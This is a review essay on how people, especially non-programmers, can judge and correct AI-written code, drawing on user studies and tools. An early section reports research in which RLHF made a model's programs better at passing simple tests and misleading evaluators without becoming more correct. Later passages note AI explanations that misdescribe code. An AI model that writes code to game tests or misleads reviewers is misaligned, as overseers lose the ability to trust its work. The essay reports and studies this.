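The figure would be 50% without any review, so the programmers' approval added little. English comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall, and poor comments made people more confident than no comments did. But people may do better with whole programs, because an assertion packs a lot of logic into one line and they can also try a program out.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience to judge whole AI-written programs. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem correctly, and could read it, write tests and run it. They still approved 29.6% of the faulty programs.

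Wen and colleagues then trained the model further to see what happens when an AI learns to win approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, but the researchers had too few human ratings of programs for this. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem.

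After this training, the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the evaluators approved 47.9% of the faulty ones. Both approval rates come from problems that the model got wrong before and after training. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The new programs had fewer separately named parts and more tangled conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on tests instead, and the faulty programs often passed them. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for that problem.

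Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training exaggerated this effect. The set-up cut off roughly a third of the programming problems before the end, so the model had to solve them from incomplete text. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code. When they corrected similar flaws in one of the original paper's question-answering experiments, the model became more accurate instead of more misleading. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people.

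Their criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary training would produce such deceptive programs. Even so, experienced readers approved them, and had approved nearly a third of the faulty programs before the disputed training began. All the evaluators could read Python, so the experiment can't show how much worse a non-programmer would have done.

### Reading code and knowing what should be there

Security faults are hard for people reading code to catch because the program usually works anyway. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks. Participants first had to show they could interpret a loop, which is code that repeats instructions, so everyone could read at least simple code. Thirty-three had an assistant based on Codex, and 14 worked without AI. Both groups could search the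 web.

On four of the five tasks, the group with AI produced fewer secure answers. On the message-encryption task, for example, 21% of its answers were both correct and fully secure, compared with 43% in the other group. Across all five tasks combined, the effect of having AI narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the evidence that AI made people's code less secure is suggestive at best. On every task, people with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did.

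One participant asked the assistant for code to sign a message digitally, which proves who sent it. The code failed to run. The participant worked out from the error messages that it needed another library, added it, wrote some tests and submitted the program when it passed. The program signed messages correctly but was insecure. Being able to read code had helped the participant fix the missing library but not notice the security flaw.

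The study also contains evidence that being able to read code helps. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits to the AI's code. A non-programmer can't make such edits by hand, but could ask the AI for them if they knew what to request. People with secure answers also tended to trust the AI less. But people who knew more about security may have been more likely to distrust the AI and edit its code, so these findings don't establish that distrust or editing made the code secure.

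A larger experiment with a newer AI did not find that assistance made code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers, mostly freelancers, each built a small web application with user accounts. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers scored the 138 working applications from 0 to 5, with one point for each kind of security flaw avoided. The average was 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with the free version and 2.3 with the paid version, but these differences were not statistically significant.

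Scores were low in every group. More than nine in ten applications were open to an attack in which another website makes a signed-in visitor's browser send commands. This was true even of developers who had written the code without AI and presumably understood it. Experience helped, but the correlation between years of programming and the security score was only 0.2, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). One developer trusted Gemini's code because they, like the secretary, didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

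In Hutchins and colleagues' terms, knowing Python shortens the articulatory distance, but the reader still has to cross the semantic distance between what the code does and what they want. For the calendar-year rule, that distance is short, because a programmer who sees `year` only has to remember that the club counts twelve months. When a protection is missing, there is no line to read, so the programmer has to know that the protection should be there.

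Being able to read code therefore helps most when the fault is in the code that was written. When the fault is an omission, knowing the subject matters more. That subject may be security, which many programmers don't know about, or the club's rules, which the secretary knows.

### Losing track of code one could read

Being able to read code helps little if the person doesn't read it, and AI can produce a great deal of code. Half of the AI-written applications in Deng and colleagues' sample had more than about 8,000 lines. If a careful reviewer reads ten lines a minute, 8,000 lines take more than 13 hours, and the AI may change some of them the next day.

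A programmer who skips this work gradually stops knowing how the program works. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls this accumulated loss of understanding "cognitive debt". Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vibe-GUIDE* that when people accept code they did not write, their understanding erodes faster than they replenish it. They connect this to the computer scientist Peter Naur's 1985 argument that programmers build a theory of a system by working on it. A programmer who writes the membership page learns where it stores payments and what else uses them. If an agent writes the page, the programmer saves that effort at first but has to learn the same things later to judge whether a change to the payments will break the reminder emails.

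Chou and colleagues built a tool, also called Vibe-GUIDE, to help programmers keep that understanding. It displays a map of the project beside the chat with the agent. Each box describes something the program does, in plain language, and labelled arrows show how the parts work together. As the agent changes the code, the map updates and highlights the affected parts. Programmers can click a box to see more detail or request a change.

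The researchers tested the tool on 16 developers with two to ten years of programming experience. Eight had the map and eight had only the chat. Each developer used an agent to add three features to an existing program, each building on the one before. They had 15 minutes per feature and a set of ready-made tests, and all 48 attempts passed.

The developers then answered questions testing their understanding of the features they had just added. They could look through the project but could no longer ask the agent anything. Although both groups had produced working features in under an hour, the median score was only 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. Nobody wrote the features by hand for comparison, so we can't tell how much using an agent reduced their understanding. The developers could also paste each task straight into the chat, which gave them little reason to study the code.

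The map may have changed what people understood. Each group earned 44 points on these questions, but the map group earned 37 of its points for explaining how parts of the program fit together, compared with 27 for the chat group. The remaining points were for exact locations in the code. The map group was also faster on the later features, taking a median of 10.3 minutes on the second, compared with 14.5 for the chat group. All of these differences are uncertain because each group had only eight people.

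People trusted the agent slightly less with the map, giving it a median of 17 out of 20, against 18 without it. They could see where it was working, but not always why, and some wanted to see the exact changes or run their own tests. None of the eight would have let the agent make such changes to a personal project unconditionally. Yet all eight admitted accepting at least some changes during the study without really checking them.

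Cognitive debt brings programmers closer to the secretary's position, but a programmer who becomes suspicious can spend a few hours reading the code and recover the understanding they have lost. The secretary never had that understanding and can't get it by reading the code. The difference between them is probably greatest for a small program like the membership page, which a programmer can read in a few minutes.

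### The missing comparison

A search of recent preprints found no experiment in which the same AI-written programs, with known faults, were judged both by people who can read code and by people who can't. The closest is probably Virk and Liu's study, but its business users never saw the code and it included no programmers for comparison. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues saw whole programs, but all of them could read code.

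Planting faults for such an experiment would be practical. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a study that did this with 917 students. The planted bugs were mostly small changes that resembled plausible mistakes, and students succeeded in about 90% of their 2,636 sessions.

A fair comparison would need at least three groups, because programmers know more than how to read. They may also be better at thinking of an input that breaks a program. One group of programmers should therefore see the code and the running program, while a second group of programmers and a group of non-programmers see only the running program. Some of the programs should be sound, since a person who rejects everything will catch every fault. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

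| Group | Faulty programs rejected | Sound programs rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who see the code | 75% | 15% | 60 points |
| Programmers who don't see the code | 55% | 15% | 40 points |
| Non-programmers | 45% | 20% | 25 points |

Here, programmers who see the code do better than non-programmers by 35 points. Seeing the code accounts for 20 of them, and the other 15 come from whatever else programmers know. If the result in the second row were nearly as good as the one in the first, teaching people to test would help them more than teaching them Python.

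The faults would have to include some that appear in ordinary use, some that need unusual input and some that never appear on the screen. An average over all of them could hide that people who can read code have a large advantage on one kind and none on another. Some programs should come from the non-programmers' own work, because an accountant might catch a wrong total that a programmer accepts, even with the code open. Participants would need to say how sure they are. The experiment should also vary the time limit, because ten minutes may be enough to run a program but not to read it.

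To measure correction, the researchers could ask each person who rejects a faulty program to write one repair request, then send it to the same AI and run hidden tests on the new version. Some participants should first get a plain description of the fault, such as "members who paid last December turn red on 1 January". If non-programmers with that description write requests that work as often as the programmers' do, their trouble with corrections comes from not knowing what is wrong. If their requests still fail more often, they also have trouble saying what they want.

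## Can the result be put in terms a non-programmer can judge?

The secretary may not need to read Python if the computer can show what the membership page does in terms the secretary already uses, as a rate gauge does for the operator of a water tank. For AI-written code, researchers have tried small examples, visible intermediate steps, trial runs on a copy, and explanations in ordinary language. The secretary might see something like this:

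| Method | What the secretary sees | What the secretary decides |
|---|---|---|
| Small example | Ana paid on 20 December and today is 2 January. One version shows her in red, the other in black. | Which version is right? |
| Intermediate steps | The year of each member's last payment, the current year, and whether they match | Is this how to work out who owes? |
| Trial run on a copy | The records that a "remove lapsed members" button would delete | Should these records go? |
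| Explanation | "Anyone who has paid this calendar year is up to date." | Is that the club's rule? |

The secretary could answer all of these questions, but some faults would not affect anything in the middle column.

### Choosing the right answer on a small example

A well-chosen input can expose a fault that dozens of ordinary trials miss, but a non-programmer may not know which input to choose. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had a computer choose the input. For each question in English, the AI model Codex wrote many queries, which are short programs that fetch information from a database, and their tool kept up to 16 that behaved differently from one another.

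One question asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. Two candidate queries went about it like this:

- Query A lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, and returns every name that is on both lists.
- Query B finds each student who has both pets and returns that student's first name.

Suppose the database contains three students:

| Student | Cat | Dog |
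|---|---|---|
| Ben Lee | Yes | Yes |
| Carla Diaz | Yes | No |
| Alice Jones | No | Yes |

Both queries return "Ben". If we add one row for Alice Smith, who has a cat but no dog, Query A returns "Alice" and "Ben", because there is now an Alice on each list, while Query B still returns only "Ben". Neither Alice has both pets, so anyone who looks at the four rows can see that "Ben" is the right answer. They reject Query A by choosing that answer, without reading either query.

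The tool finds such a database by generating large random ones and picking one on which the most likely queries return different results. It then removes rows, trying to keep the results different, until no more than 30 rows remain. People in the study saw about eight rows at a time.

People make mistakes, so the tool doesn't discard a query after one answer. It lowers the query's probability instead. Suppose Codex's output makes Query A 60% likely and Query B 40% likely, and that people choose the right answer 80% of the time and each of two wrong answers 10% of the time. After one person chooses "Ben", the probability of Query B is:

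(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 84%

If a second person independently makes the same choice, it rises to about 98%.

Zhong and colleagues tried this with 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL, the language of the queries. The students watched a 12-minute video, then answered 240 questions from a standard collection. On average, two or three students answered each question. Their individual answers were right 72% of the time. The queries selected from their combined answers were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice.

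The database experts who had originally written queries for the collection also scored 75%. They did better than the students on the easy questions (93% to 83%) but worse on the hard ones (63% to 73%), though not on the very hardest. Some of the experts' queries looked right but failed in unusual cases. For "Who is the youngest person?", one returned a single name even if two people tied for youngest.

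The comparison may slightly favor the students. Two of the researchers used the same tool to decide which queries were correct, and changed 61 of the experts' 240 queries. They were therefore most likely to notice the kinds of fault that the tool is good at exposing, although the lead researcher behind the original collection agreed with the corrections. The students also chose from Codex's candidates, whereas the experts wrote their queries without that help.

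This is strong evidence that people can choose between programs they can't read. But the right query has to be among the candidates, and for 12% of the questions it wasn't. If every version of the membership page used the calendar-year rule, they would all give the same result for Ana, and the tool wouldn't ask about her. The tool also compares only what programs return, so two versions that store passwords differently but let the same people sign in would look identical.

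The person also has to know the right answer. One example required adding 170,115 and 50,456, and another asked how many friends Kyle had when there were two Kyles. Some students found the work so boring that they wouldn't do it again. A whole application would be harder still, because the tool would have to find a small, revealing example among everything people might do in the application.

### Showing the steps in between

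Showing intermediate steps can expose a faulty rule even when the final result happens to be right. On 5 December, the membership page looks correct, but a column with the year of each member's last payment would show that the code had dropped the day and month. The secretary might then ask how the page can tell when twelve months have passed.

Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *ColDeco*, built a tool that creates such columns for AI-written spreadsheet calculations. In their example, an analyst wants everyone's initials. The tool can split the calculation into "helper columns":

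| Name | First | Middle | Last | Initials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Mathison Turing | A | M | T | AMT |
| William Smith | W | Empty | S | Empty |

The code fails for anyone without a middle name, and the helper columns show where. ColDeco also groups rows that the code handles in similar ways and displays one row from each group, so the analyst doesn't have to search a long table. Here, nine people have initials and two do not, so the analyst sees one of each.

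The tool groups rows by simple features, such as whether a value is missing or positive, so it may group a wrong number with right ones that share those features. It can also only use rows already in the spreadsheet, so it won't suggest trying a January date.

In a test of ColDeco, 24 spreadsheet users each judged four AI-written columns, two with helper columns available and two without. They reached the right verdict in 43 of 48 attempts on the simpler columns but only 20 of 48 on the harder ones, where they ran out of time in 16 attempts and gave a wrong verdict in 12. Both simpler columns were correct and both harder ones were faulty, so part of the difference may come from a tendency to approve whatever the AI produced.

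Helper columns did not measurably improve the verdicts. On one of the harder tasks, six people with the columns were wrong, compared with three without, though this difference could be due to chance. Those using the columns had to split the calculation four times to reach the values that mattered. Participants still liked the feature, rating it about 4.5 out of 5. Eighteen of the 24 were at least moderately experienced programmers, so the secretary might find the repeated splitting even more confusing.

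*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result. Live programming runs a program continually as someone edits it and shows the values each line produces. The researchers asked 17 Python users, mostly students, to judge several AI-written programs. Eight saw live values, and nine had to run the code themselves.

One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. In "banana", "an" and "na" both occur twice, so the answer should be "an". A program that returns "na" looks right, because no pair is more common, but a list of the counts shows the tie. Five of the eight people who had live values found the fault by looking at intermediate values like these.

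Three people without live values accepted a faulty program. On a second task, three people in the same group ran out of time before they could decide. Nobody with live values did either, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The secretary could probably understand a list of counts, but the editor places it beside Python code. A useful display for non-programmers would have to label the values in terms other than code.

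### Pausing an agent at each step

A coding agent may carry out many steps before the user sees anything. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* tests an agent called PISTA that pauses along the way. The researchers first watched eight people, half of them from computer science, use a simpler version to work out what a food warehouse should order. They sorted the difficulties by gulf:

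- Evaluation: people could not question the agent about its choices or easily see the calculations behind its results.
- Execution: five people hesitated to change a step because they couldn't predict what else would change.
- Envisioning: three had trouble stating their requirements at the start, and all eight wanted help in knowing what to question or try.

The execution difficulty also involves evaluation, because these people could type a correction but had no easy way to see its consequences or undo it.

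PISTA therefore shows the formula used at each step, the cells it affects and the reason for it. The user can ask about the step or change it, and the agent then redoes the later steps while keeping the old version for comparison. The researchers tested this by asking 16 people with Excel experience to do one financial task with PISTA and another with the same agent without these features. Twelve were graduate students and the other four worked in financial analytics.

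Participants met 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. An average of 2.12 problems were found per session with PISTA, compared with 1.75 without it, but the count includes problems that the tool flagged. The researchers call the success rates comparable and report no significant difference in the number of problems found.

PISTA did improve people's understanding. Afterwards, they gave more detailed accounts of what the agent had done. They also corrected the agent with shorter requests, averaging 13 words instead of 28, because they could point to one step without restating the whole task.

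People also trusted PISTA more, and one participant felt less need to check its work thoroughly. The researchers welcome this trust because people had taken part in each decision. But the finished spreadsheets were hardly any better, so that trust could also lead people to check less than they should.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people used a spreadsheet agent that first presented a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. People preferred it to an agent that started work immediately, and they made fewer refinements afterwards, but the final workbooks were not notably different. A plan is easy to read, but the code may not do what the plan describes.

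### Running the program on a copy

Showing intermediate steps usually means running the program, which is dangerous if the program deletes files. ShellVis, Horowitz and Heer's tool for scripts, runs the program on a simulated copy of the user's files. It shows what each line printed and which files that line added, changed or removed, next to the line itself.

With the script that deletes too much, the user could see the whole "users" folder disappear when the script reaches the blank line, while the real folder stays intact. A non-programmer can understand a list of deleted folders and judge whether the script should have deleted them. However, ShellVis shows only one pass through a loop at a time, with a slider to move between them. Several participants pointed out that users could miss odd behaviour in the passes not on display. If the list had thousands of names, the user might never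 look at the blank line. An earlier tool called try gives one summary of all the files a command has changed, which may suit a non-programmer better.

ShellVis isolates only changes to files, so a script could still send emails or delete an account on another company's server. The prototype's protection for files is also incomplete, because a script that gives a file's full location on the disk can reach the original. Horowitz and Heer say this makes the prototype unsuitable for users who don't know about the limitation. They suggest that a future version could pause before an outside action and ask the user to approve it or supply a simulated reply.

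### Does better evaluation also help with asking?

Horowitz and Heer considered whether ShellVis, a tool for the gulf of evaluation, could also help with the gulf of execution. The seven people who tried it had one to 20 years of experience with scripts, and their most common complaint was that they couldn't remember how to write the commands. ShellVis shows what a command does only after someone has typed it. Participants generally agreed that it wouldn't help them decide what to type, though one thought its error messages might offer clues.

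But the display did help them write scripts in a broader sense, because they used earlier results to plan the next step and work out why the last one had failed. The secretary could benefit in the same way and wouldn't need to remember the commands, because the AI writes them. Someone who sees the folder disappear at a blank line can ask the AI to skip blank lines. Three participants thought ShellVis would be useful for checking AI-written scripts, but the study did not test this, and Horowitz and Heer warn against drawing conclusions about people new to scripting.

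Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, describe the opposite process, in which poor evaluation leads to poor requests. Suppose someone asks an AI for a "professional dashboard" and gets a dark screen. They can't tell whether the word "professional" led to the dark colours, so they don't know what to change in the request. An imprecise correction then produces another result that is hard to interpret, and the two gulfs make each other worse.

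One tool lists the design choices it finds in the user's request and in the finished screen, and lets the user edit them. People who tried it felt more in control of both asking for what they wanted and judging the result. This supports the proposed link between the two gulfs, but feeling more in control doesn't mean they made better corrections. The idea that the gulfs reinforce each other also comes mainly from earlier studies of designers.

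The live programming experiment suggests caution, because live values helped people find the fault with tied letter pairs, but some of them then ran out of time trying to fix it. Ferdowsi and colleagues concluded that live values help with repairs when someone already has possible fixes in mind. Those participants edited the code largely by hand, whereas the secretary could report the tie to an AI and leave the fix to it. Better evaluation should therefore help most when the AI can repair a fault from a description of it.

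### Explanations in ordinary language

Asking the AI to explain its code is much easier than building any of these tools, but people who can check code in other ways seldom ask. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientific programmers' accounts of checking AI-written code mentioned running it and 19.4% mentioned reading it, but only 2.8% mentioned asking the AI to explain it. The secretary has fewer other ways to check code and so has more to gain from an explanation.

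A good description of what the code does could expose most faults. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) reports that such a description would reveal 156 of 191 faults in code from DeepSeek and 169 of 203 in code from Opus, more than 80% for each. Often the code followed the general request but handled a detail differently from how the user wanted, for instance by leaving out records the user expected to keep. The calendar-year rule is a fault of this kind.

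Most of the remaining faults involved technical details, such as choosing the wrong ready-made function or giving it the wrong kind of input. An explanation can name the function, but the reader needs to know how it works to judge whether it was the right choice.

These figures are for faults that an accurate description could reveal to an attentive reader. Virk and Liu found that business users missed serious flaws even after the researchers had corrected the explanations by hand. Some wanted forecasts or graphs instead of a description of the method. One marketing chief complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". Such users may find a small example easier to judge than a paragraph of explanation.

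The explanation may also be wrong, because the AI may describe what it meant the code to do rather than what the code does. Suppose the AI means to count twelve months but makes a mistake in the code. If it explains what it meant to do, the secretary will read about a twelve-month rule and approve a page that doesn't follow it. The secretary can more easily catch a misunderstanding about the club. If the AI thinks that subscriptions end with the calendar year, it may write code for that rule and explain the rule correctly, and the secretary can then see that the rule is wrong.

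In the live programming experiment, one of the participants who accepted a faulty program had relied on its comments, including a false claim that it settled ties alphabetically. This participant could read Python but still missed the mismatch between the comment and the code.

Models can make this mistake when they describe other code too. In *Specify What?* (2024), a model was asked to write specifications for eight faulty programs. When a fault was obvious, the model usually ignored it and described what the program seemed meant to do, based on clues such as names in the code. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found the opposite tendency in a model that judged whether tests were correct. The model tended to accept the behaviour of faulty code as right. That tendency would be useful in an explanation, because the reader needs to know what the code does, but it makes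 the model a poor judge of whether the code is right.

Both results come from models that are now old. A more recent paper, *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), gives an example in which a model misidentified the cause of a fault and then confirmed its own explanation when asked to check it. One example can't show how often this happens. Virk and Liu corrected the explanations in their experiment before anyone saw them, so the experiment can't show how often a wrong explanation persuades a non-programmer to accept faulty code.

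One way to avoid the problem is to translate the code into English by fixed rules, as ColDeco and the spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues do. Such a translation can't just repeat the user's request, but it works only for the types of code its designers planned for. Even an accurate translation can leave an error hidden. ColDeco correctly described the initials as the first characters of the first, middle and last names, but this doesn't show that William Smith, who has no middle name, will get no initials.

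The secretary can test an explanation without reading any Python by treating it as a prediction. If members turn red twelve months after their last payment, Ana should still be in black on 2 January. The secretary can ask the AI for a way to change the date on a copy of the page, then enter 2 January and look at Ana's row. If she is in red, the explanation doesn't match the code.

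## Can earlier questions or automatic checks take over part of the judging?

Small examples, intermediate steps and explanations help a user judge code that the AI has already written. The AI can also reduce how much the user has to judge by asking about the requirements before it writes anything, and so can an automatic tool that checks the program afterwards and reports what it finds.

### Sandwiching

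Testing whether such help works is hard because a non-expert may be satisfied with a bad result. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment called sandwiching, in which the model is placed between a non-expert and an expert. The non-expert uses some method to steer the model, which can do the task but may not do what the person wants. The expert, who could judge the work unaided, takes no part in the steering and scores the result. The closer the non-expert gets to the result an expert supervisor would have achieved, the better the method.

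Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching in 2022 with multiple-choice questions. People working with a model answered more accurately than either did alone. But each question had a known answer. In a sandwiching experiment on the membership page, the secretary would be the non-expert, a coding agent would be the model, and the expert would have to be a programmer who also knew the club's rules.

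### Asking before any code exists

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, apply sandwiching to a system that interviews a user about a website and then writes a requirements document, which describes what the site must do. With the secretary, the interview might go like this:

1. The secretary asks for a page that shows who owes a subscription. The system divides the job into a tree with five main branches: an overview, the core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, the business rules, and the design. Each branch splits into smaller topics, such as when a subscription runs out.
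2. The system takes one topic at a time and asks closed questions, which the secretary answers by choosing or ranking options. Does a subscription last twelve months from payment, or until 31 December? The secretary can also answer "don't know" or "don't care".
3. The system condenses the answers into a short statement of what the secretary prefers and adds it to a running record.
4. It uses the record to revise the rest of the tree. If the club never sends reminders, there is no need to ask how to word them.
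5. When no topics remain, the system writes the requirements document.

An interview like this can uncover a requirement the user left out of the request and raise one the user didn't know existed, such as a rule about who may read the database.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 cases based on real websites. For each site, an AI wrote a detailed requirements document. A second AI, DeepSeek-R1, simulated a non-expert user who wanted what this document described but opened with a vague request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". A third AI, standing in for the expert, scored the finished document by the share of the original requirements it met.

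The researchers compared the interview with an ordinary free-form conversation and with a single request to a coding agent. (Codex here is OpenAI's coding agent, not the older model of the same name.)

| Model | Single request to a coding agent | Free dialogue | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
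| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree of questions scored highest with all three models, but the size of its advantage depends on the comparison. Zhou and colleagues' headline improvement of 54% compares Gemini's score of 0.554 with its 0.359 for free dialogue. Gemini scored 0.464 with a single request, and the improvement over that is 19%. For Claude, the improvement over a single request is under 4%. The 54% may also be too high, because a plain average of Gemini's scores on the five branches gives 0.53 for the questions and 0.40 for free dialogue, an improvement of 31%.

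The coding agents couldn't ask the user questions, so their scores don't show how well they would do if they could. Closed questions alone, without the tree, still gave a moderate improvement over free dialogue. Carrying preferences forward from one topic to the next improved results further.

The simulated users are a bigger limitation. DeepSeek-R1 had a complete document to consult, so it always had a settled intention for the questions to uncover. A secretary who has never thought about members who pay half the fee has to form one on the spot. DeepSeek-R1's answers were otherwise fairly close to those of human annotators, who agreed with each other on 72% of a set of test questions. DeepSeek-R1 matched them on 68% of the questions where they agreed.

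The researchers also hired one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The scores again rose as the interview went on. In one case, about a tool for monitoring a website's speed, the system asked how sensitive the alerts should be and what should count as slow. The person replied "recommended" to both, which is reasonable for someone who doesn't know but leaves the decision to the AI.

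Zhou and colleagues scored documents rather than code because reviewing a large body of code takes expertise, and coding mistakes would have obscured whether the AI had understood the user. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from some of the documents. According to an AI judge, the sites met 66% of the requirements after an interview and 34% without one. The benefit of interviewing can therefore carry through to the finished product, although checking for wanted features doesn't test for hidden faults.

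The interview mainly helps the user cross the gulf of execution, but it also gives them a standard for judging the result. A secretary who has just chosen "twelve months from payment" has a reason to look at the members who paid in December. But if the system misunderstands an early answer, it may carry the mistake into everything that follows. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise against using the system where safety is critical.

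### Tests that the user approves

An answer to a question can also become a test that a computer can run on the code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called TiCoder that does this. The AI writes several versions of a program and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every version. It then shows the user one test and asks whether the expected output is right.

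TiCoder picks the test that divides the versions most evenly. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. If five of ten versions pass and five fail, the score is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. If nine pass and one fails, it is 1 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.11, and if all ten pass or all ten fail, it is 0. An even split is best because TiCoder can then discard half the versions whichever way the user answers. This resembles how Zhong and colleagues chose small databases for their students, and it has the same weakness, because TiCoder never asks about a fault that all the versions share.

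Suppose a user asks for code that finds the items two lists share. TiCoder shows the user a test in which the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. If the user says this is wrong, they have decided that the result must not contain repeats, and TiCoder drops every version of the code that keeps them.

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three tasks each. In each task, they had to find the correct program among five AI-written versions, or say that none was correct. They succeeded 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time when they first approved or rejected two tests. Some of this improvement may come from having fewer programs to choose from, since correct answers to the tests left only three or four. In a third condition, the programmers had to supply the tests' expected outputs themselves. They succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without help.

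One task shows why supplying an output is harder than judging a proposed one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too. After a mistaken answer, TiCoder throws away every correct version of the program, so they recommend letting users skip a test.

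All the participants could program, and they could still read the remaining versions after answering, while the secretary would have only the tests. But the secretary may find it easier to answer whether Ana should be in red than the programmers found it to answer a question about sorted lists.

Approved tests also remain useful after the first version, because a computer can rerun them whenever the AI changes the page and report any that fail. If the secretary has approved tests for several members, rerunning them will reveal a repair that helps one member but breaks the page for another.

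### AI reviewers

Tests check only the cases that somebody has thought of. An AI reviewer can look for faults that no test covers, even when the user cannot read code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained an early example, CriticGPT, at OpenAI (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to hide subtle faults in AI-written code and compared CriticGPT's reviews with those of other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

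CriticGPT caught many more of the planted faults. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also get through. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could exploit the check with a similarly named folder.

But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent and trivial faults than the contractors did. Longer reviews caught more real faults but also contained more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports. They could do this because they were able to check its comments against the code, which the secretary can't do.

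AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI could both write and review code with little or no human supervision. They collected faults that people had found in 98 open-source projects and gave AI reviewers the code changes that had introduced those faults, without mentioning that anything was wrong. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named the known fault among its five most serious findings 71.9% of the time. Five months earlier, Opus 4.6 had managed 47.7%.

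The best AI reviewer did better on faults that human reviewers had caught before accepting the change (79.6%) than on faults discovered only afterwards (64.2%). Performance also dropped sharply on a company's private code, where spotting a fault more often depended on knowing the wider project. The AI reviewers spent most of their time reading and searching, seldom ran the code, and sometimes relied on a misleading comment or description. An AI reviewer might therefore pass the calendar-year rule because it matches the page's description of subscriptions as ending in December.

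Other results are much lower. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best reviewer found about a third of 174 known faults from 11 open-source projects. This doesn't contradict the 71.9%, because the study used older models, including GPT-5.2, and different faults, but it does show how much a reviewer's success depends on the model and the kind of fault.

Their most relevant result for a non-programmer is that Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known faults, even though the AI judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A secretary who rated reviewers by how sensible their comments sounded might trust this one.

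### What the user does with a review

Even a good reviewer leaves the secretary with a decision. Suppose that 40 of every 100 membership pages have a serious fault. A reviewer catches 72% of these faults and raises a false alarm about 20% of the sound pages. (The 40% and 20% are invented.) Then:

- The reviewer raises an alarm about 41 pages, of which 29 are faulty and 12 are sound.
- It raises no alarm about 59 pages, of which 11 are faulty and 48 are sound.

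A clean review raises the chance that a page is sound from 60% to about 81%. This helps, but nearly one in five approved pages still has a serious fault. Running the same reviewer again may not help much, because it may miss the same fault for the same reason.

In this example, 29% of alarms are false, and the secretary has to decide what to do about each one. "Anyone on the internet can read the members' addresses" needs little thought, because no club wants that. "Subscriptions end on 31 December" may describe a fault or the club's rule, and the secretary knows which. But the secretary may not understand "The date comparison ignores time zones".

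The secretary could tell the AI to fix everything on the reviewer's list, but it may then alter working code. It might be better to ask the reviewer for a demonstration. If the reviewer says that the "/safedir" check is unsafe, it should be able to open a file in "/safedir2" and show the result. The secretary can judge that result without understanding the check. A failed demonstration is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the reviewer may have found a real fault but chosen a poor example.

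Putting an expert in charge of the decision doesn't always help either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which experienced developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found didn't rise, and they didn't save any time.

### Proofs that a computer can check

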